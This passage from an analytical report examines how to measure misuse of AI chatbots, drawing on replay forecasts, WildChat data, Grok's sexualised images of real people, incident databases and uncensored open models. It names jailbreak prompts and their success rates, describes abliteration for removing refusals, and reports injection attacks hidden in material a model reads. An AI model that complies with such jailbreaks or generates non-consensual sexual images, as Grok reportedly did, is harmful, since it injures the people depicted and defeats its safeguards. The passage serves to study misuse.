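The sample also omits many of the people most likely to misuse a model. Like Chatterji and colleagues' sample, it leaves out business accounts and people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It also leaves out temporary chats, programming sessions in Codex, conversations with attached files, and all API traffic, so it would miss a criminal group that runs its phishing software through the API. Checking the forecasts after release can't reveal this problem, because the rates measured after release come from the same limited group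 of users. The researchers accept that their figures best represent that group.

Each replayed conversation also contains the old model's earlier replies. If the old model refused a request for malware and the user gave up, the replay can show that the new model would have agreed, but not what the user would have requested next. The old replies may also influence the new model, which may be more likely to continue a harmful conversation than to start one. Williams and colleagues answer that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments. That is a good reason not to worry about common behaviours in ordinary conversations, but it is less reassuring about the few users who build up to a harmful request over many messages.

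Skilled attackers will also change their approach when the model changes. A replay contains only the wording people tried on the old model. If the new model resists that wording but is vulnerable to another, the forecast will look excellent, even though attackers will look for the weakness as soon as the model is available. Ordinary users who want a recipe have no such reason to adapt, so replay could work well for them and still fail badly for attackers.

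OpenAI calls deployment simulation "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial testing, in which people or other models deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In one such test of Astra, automated attackers read each answer and adjust their next attempt, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Another test used attacks hidden in material that the model reads while it works. OpenAI reports that with 15 attempts per scenario, these attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra with safeguards and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are much better evidence of how the two models would respond to a determined attacker than a replay would be, but they don't measure how many users will make 15 attempts.

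## Evidence from outside the providers, and misuse that moves between models

Most figures about misuse come from providers' own records, which outsiders can rarely audit. For example, only OpenAI can count how many people make 15 attempts to get something harmful out of ChatGPT. Outside researchers have to work with conversations users agreed to publish, images a chatbot posted in public, and reports of harm from victims and journalists. Some of this evidence uses the providers' figures, so not all of it is independent.

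### Conversations that users agreed to publish

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat*, the public dataset that OpenAI replayed to test its forecasts, by offering free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to anyone who let them publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about 1.04 million conversations from some 205,000 IP addresses. LMSYS-Chat-1M, the other public dataset, has a million conversations from about 210,000 users.

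Zhao and colleagues searched WildChat for toxic content with two automatic classifiers, OpenAI's Moderation tool and Detoxify. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of users' messages and 6.58% of the chatbot's replies. They also ran Moderation alone on other collections, including ShareGPT, which consists of conversations people chose to share online.

| Collection | Users' messages flagged by Moderation | Chatbot's replies flagged by Moderation |
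|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| ShareGPT | 0.16% | 0.28% |

The LMSYS figures come from a random subset of only 1,000 examples, so they could easily be off by a percentage point. The gap between WildChat and ShareGPT is far too large to be sampling error. WildChat users' messages were about 38 times as likely to be toxic as ShareGPT users', probably because ShareGPT contains conversations that people chose to share, and few people share their erotic role-play.

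None of these figures measures the rate of misuse. Moderation labeled 88.5% of the toxic messages from WildChat's users as sexual, and much of that may be fiction that harms nobody. A phishing email is usually polite, so a toxicity classifier would miss it.

WildChat does provide a rare outside look at detection. Moderation flagged only 46% of the users' messages that Detoxify flagged, and Detoxify flagged 62% of those that Moderation did. When the researchers read examples that only one tool had flagged, most were truly toxic. Each tool therefore missed a good deal of toxic text, although toxic text should be much easier to spot than a disguised request for malware. (OpenAI may use better tools to police ChatGPT than the one it offers to developers.)

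WildChat's users also differ from a provider's customers. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that the service was free, needed no account and had none of the usual rate limits. It may have attracted people with less money, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to test the model with explicit requests. About 16% of the conversations came from Russia and 10% from China. In a sample of English conversations, 62% were for creative writing or similar help, while writing of every kind made up 24% to 36% of messages in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT.

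A few heavy users can also distort the results. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyses a later WildChat release of 4.8 million conversations, removed 3,099 addresses that had contributed 677,000 conversations, about 218 each. It also found huge, unexplained spikes in traffic towards the end of the period.

WildChat's anonymity probably attracted more sexual requests than an ordinary service gets. But users had to agree twice before they could start, and a professional fraudster has little reason to let researchers publish his conversations. WildChat may well overstate crude misuse and understate organised crime, so no single correction would turn its rates into ChatGPT's.

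The collection also seems to show a change in the models' disposition. In April and May 2023 the chatbot's replies were toxic more often than users' messages, but after June they were toxic less often than the messages. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to an update OpenAI made to its models on 27 June. Their explanation is plausible, and comparing replies with messages partly accounts for changes in what people asked. However, the researchers had to suspend their GPT-4 service from July to October because of its cost, so the mix of models changed at almost the same time. Comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies before and after the update would separate the two explanations.

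### Counting Grok's images from outside

Most chatbots answer in private, but Grok, made by xAI (now SpaceXAI), also has an account on the social network X, where it posts images on request. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual positions. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could sample them.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports two estimates, one by *The New York Times* and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit. The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The research group AI Forensics gives a third count in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

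| | *New York Times* | CCDH | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the sample | 1–7 January | 29 December–8 January | 25 December–1 January |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 | Over 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone | People in minimal attire |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | None |

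According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and scaled this up to 3,002,712. The sampling error in that total is only about 30,000 either way. The difference between the newspaper's 1.8 million and CCDH's 3.0 million comes mainly from what each group counted. The newspaper left out men and meant its estimate to be conservative, while CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear.

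CCDH's estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which implies about 23,000 in total, but sampling error alone means the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging people's ages could widen that range considerably.

Neither count measured consent. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, nevertheless describes all three million images as non-consensual in its AI-written summary. Many surely were, given what users were asking for, but the samples can't show how many.

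The companies disclosed very little. X and xAI did not respond to Conger and colleagues' requests for comment. X's head of product announced record engagement on 6 January without mentioning the images. According to TechSpot, Musk wrote that he knew of "Literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. CCDH's figures do not strictly contradict him, because a sexualised image need not show a naked person, but anyone who relied on his statement would have badly misjudged the problem. A post from Grok's account admitted safeguard lapses and "images depicting minors in minimal clothing", according to Reuters' *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026). Because that account mostly publishes the chatbot's automatic replies, the post is weaker evidence than a statement from xAI would be.

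The closest figure to an enforcement total came from Indian government sources, who said X had blocked about 3,500 posts and 600 accounts (ThePrint's *‘3,500 obscene posts & 600 accounts blocked’* (2026)). That is about one blocked post for every 500 images in the newspaper's lower estimate. The two figures differ in scope, since X was responding to a complaint from one country, but readers could not have guessed from the 3,500 blocked posts alone that the images might number in the millions.

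Counts of images reflect both exposure and disposition, and separating the two requires data on the requests. AI Forensics collected 50,000 requests. The share of undressing requests that Grok fulfilled would directly estimate the product's disposition. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) describes Reuters tests that come closer to this. In those tests, Grok kept producing sexualised images even when told that the people shown had not consented.

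*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that by 13–14 January fewer than 10% of the images Grok posted on X showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. AI Forensics interprets the drop as a sign of new safeguards. But on 8 January X had also limited image requests to paying users, who may want different images and are easier to identify. Grok's separate app and website could still produce far more explicit images than the account on X. Some people may have stopped making requests in public and continued in private, where nobody outside the company can count them.

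A regulator might be able to. Ofcom, the British media regulator, has used its legal powers to collect information from X since January, but its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in mid-October. Ofcom had made no finding on illegal content, and its public account gives no figures for the images.

### Incident databases and victims

The OECD's database has one entry for the three million Grok images, while another entry may cover a single death. The number of entries therefore reflects how many stories journalists wrote more than how much harm occurred.

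*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use such records without making that mistake. An analyst first defines a precise question, then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares their growth. Recorded incidents give only a lower bound on harm. If harm grows more slowly than exposure, the system has become safer per use, even if more people are being hurt.

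They tried this on conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, asking how often chatbots encouraged these or failed to discourage them. The OECD's database had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general commentary, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the count was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of that increase comes from two of the twelve entries for 2025, one of which is a news item about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

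Because the incident records gave only a weak lower bound, Mengesha and colleagues also built an estimate from other figures. They estimated that weekly American chatbot users rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million by December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's rate for ChatGPT. They then applied failure rates derived from OpenAI's tests, which fell from about 60% to 8% by late 2025.

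| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Undesired responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% |

The paper concludes that chatbots became safer per conversation while total harm grew. That may be right, but it isn't an outside check on OpenAI, because the 0.15% and the failure rates both come from OpenAI. The fall from 60% to 33% only restates OpenAI's report that its newer models do better. The totals are also probably much too high, because OpenAI's test conversations were harder than ordinary ones.

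Mengesha and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that a stable bias cancels out when two years are compared. This works if the tests exaggerate failures by the same factor for every model, but a new model that learned to handle the hardest conversations might have improved less on ordinary ones. The researchers rate their confidence as medium. When they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, their method gave 58.6% of the weight to their conclusion, 31.6% to no clear answer, and 9.8% to harm per conversation having risen.

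The method works less well for deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers hide what they do and failed attacks go unreported. Verizon's 2026 breach report can't confirm Anthropic's account of how attackers use AI, because it relies on Anthropic's data for that subject. Verizon's own breach records are independent, but the evidence from a break-in seldom shows whether a chatbot wrote the phishing email.

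Asking victims avoids some of these problems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% of whom (about 350 people) said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Such a survey covers every image generator, including those whose makers publish nothing. However, it misses people who never found out about the images, and at rates this low a few careless answers could inflate the result. Few victims could identify the model, so a survey can measure the total harm fairly well but not how much any one provider contributed.

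### Models that no provider watches

Some of those images probably came from models that no company monitors. Anyone can download an "open" model and run it on their own computer, where a provider has no account to ban or log to analyse. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies a 4chan board where people request sexual images of real people and others make them. It links the growth of such abuse to downloadable image and video models like Stable Diffusion and Wan.

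In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched Hugging Face for uncensored text models, which they define as models that lack proper safeguards and can therefore produce harmful content. Some developers make these models by training an existing model on toxic material or on data with every refusal removed. Others use abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that produces refusals and deletes it. This takes less computation because it requires no further training.

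Hugging Face hosted more than 700,000 language models by June 2024, too many to test one by one. Lin and colleagues mapped how 17,104 of them descended from one another and from known datasets. A model is probably uncensored if it was trained on a toxic dataset or copied from an uncensored model, and the researchers used this to identify 11,598 uncensored models. They tested 84 of these at random and all were uncensored, so the share wrongly identified is probably below about 3.6%.

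The count of uncensored models is therefore fairly reliable, but downloads are not a reliable measure of misuse. Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the models had over a million downloads each, and one, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million. But Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a general-purpose model that developers use to build others, and it counts as uncensored because it has no moderation, so most of its downloads may have nothing to do with crime.

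The applications built on these models are better evidence. The researchers found 52 web services and 229 open-source programs that used them, mostly for uncensored chat and erotic role-play, though some offered help with hacking or malicious code. One service, Muah.AI, reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. On three underground forums, the researchers found 32 listings related to uncensored models, and experienced members taught newcomers to build their own alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. These findings confirm that misuse happens outside the large providers, but they don't show how much, or how many of these users had first tried ChatGPT or Claude.

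### How a model's behaviour changes who uses it

A model's answers influence what people ask it next, although the expected-harm formula treats exposure and disposition as separate factors. WildChat has some direct evidence of this influence. Zhao and colleagues tracked seven popular "jailbreaks", prompts that people copy from the internet to get round a model's rules. The third column is the number of uses divided by the number of users.

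| Jailbreak | Users | Uses per user | Replies flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| EroticaChan | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| JailMommy | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |
| NsfwGPT | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| Alphabreak | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| Do Anything Now | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |

The two jailbreaks that worked least often were also the two that people repeated least. Users seem to have kept using the prompts that worked and given up on the rest, but seven prompts are too few to prove it. Users' motives could also explain the pattern, since people who want erotica may want a lot of it, while many who tried Do Anything Now were perhaps only curious.

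A permissive model can attract misuse in the same way. Grok produced 311,762 images on X in the nine days before Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and over 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December. Everyone on X could see which requests Grok would fulfil. Capability also attracts people. A criminal group attacked some thirty AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model.

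Refusals can lead people to take their requests to another model. Suppose a provider's model receives 10,000 harmful requests, gives harmful answers to 20% of them and refuses the rest. Half of the refused requests move to an uncensored model, which answers 90% of them. The provider's model gives 2,000 harmful answers and the uncensored model gives 3,600, for a total of 5,600. If the provider then reduces its rate to 5%, its model gives 500 harmful answers, but the uncensored model now gives 4,275. The provider can truthfully report a 75% reduction, although the total across both models has fallen by only about 15%, to 4,775.

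More generally, if T is the number of harmful requests and p is the share that the provider's model answers harmfully, then:

total harm = T × [p + (1 − p) × m × h × r]

Here m is the share of refused requests that move, h is the average number of harmful answers each of these leads to elsewhere, and r is how severe those answers are compared with the provider's. Each harmful answer the provider prevents reduces the total by 1 − m × h × r, which is 0.55 in the example. If people who moved to an uncensored model got three harmful answers there for each refused request, h would be 3 and the total would rise by half an answer for every one the provider prevented.

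The value of r probably varies widely between kinds of misuse. A small free model can write spam about as well as the best commercial one, so a provider that refuses to write spam may do little more than move it to another model. But if only the strongest models can give useful help with a dangerous pathogen, a refusal prevents most of the harm even if everyone who is refused tries another model.

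The threat reports contain cases of both outcomes. Anthropic's ban did not stop the Malian surveillance platform, whereas the bird flu researcher who resorted to weaker models presumably got worse help. OpenAI has also observed operators using several models for one job, and they don't need to switch to another when one refuses.

A low rate of misuse can mean that a provider's model behaves well or that it receives few harmful requests. In the second case, users may have taken their harmful requests to a rival's model.

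OpenAI and Anthropic could measure part of this movement. They already share tips, and by matching the accounts they ban, they could find out how many banned users later appear at the other company, and how soon. Neither company would see people who had downloaded a model and were using it offline.
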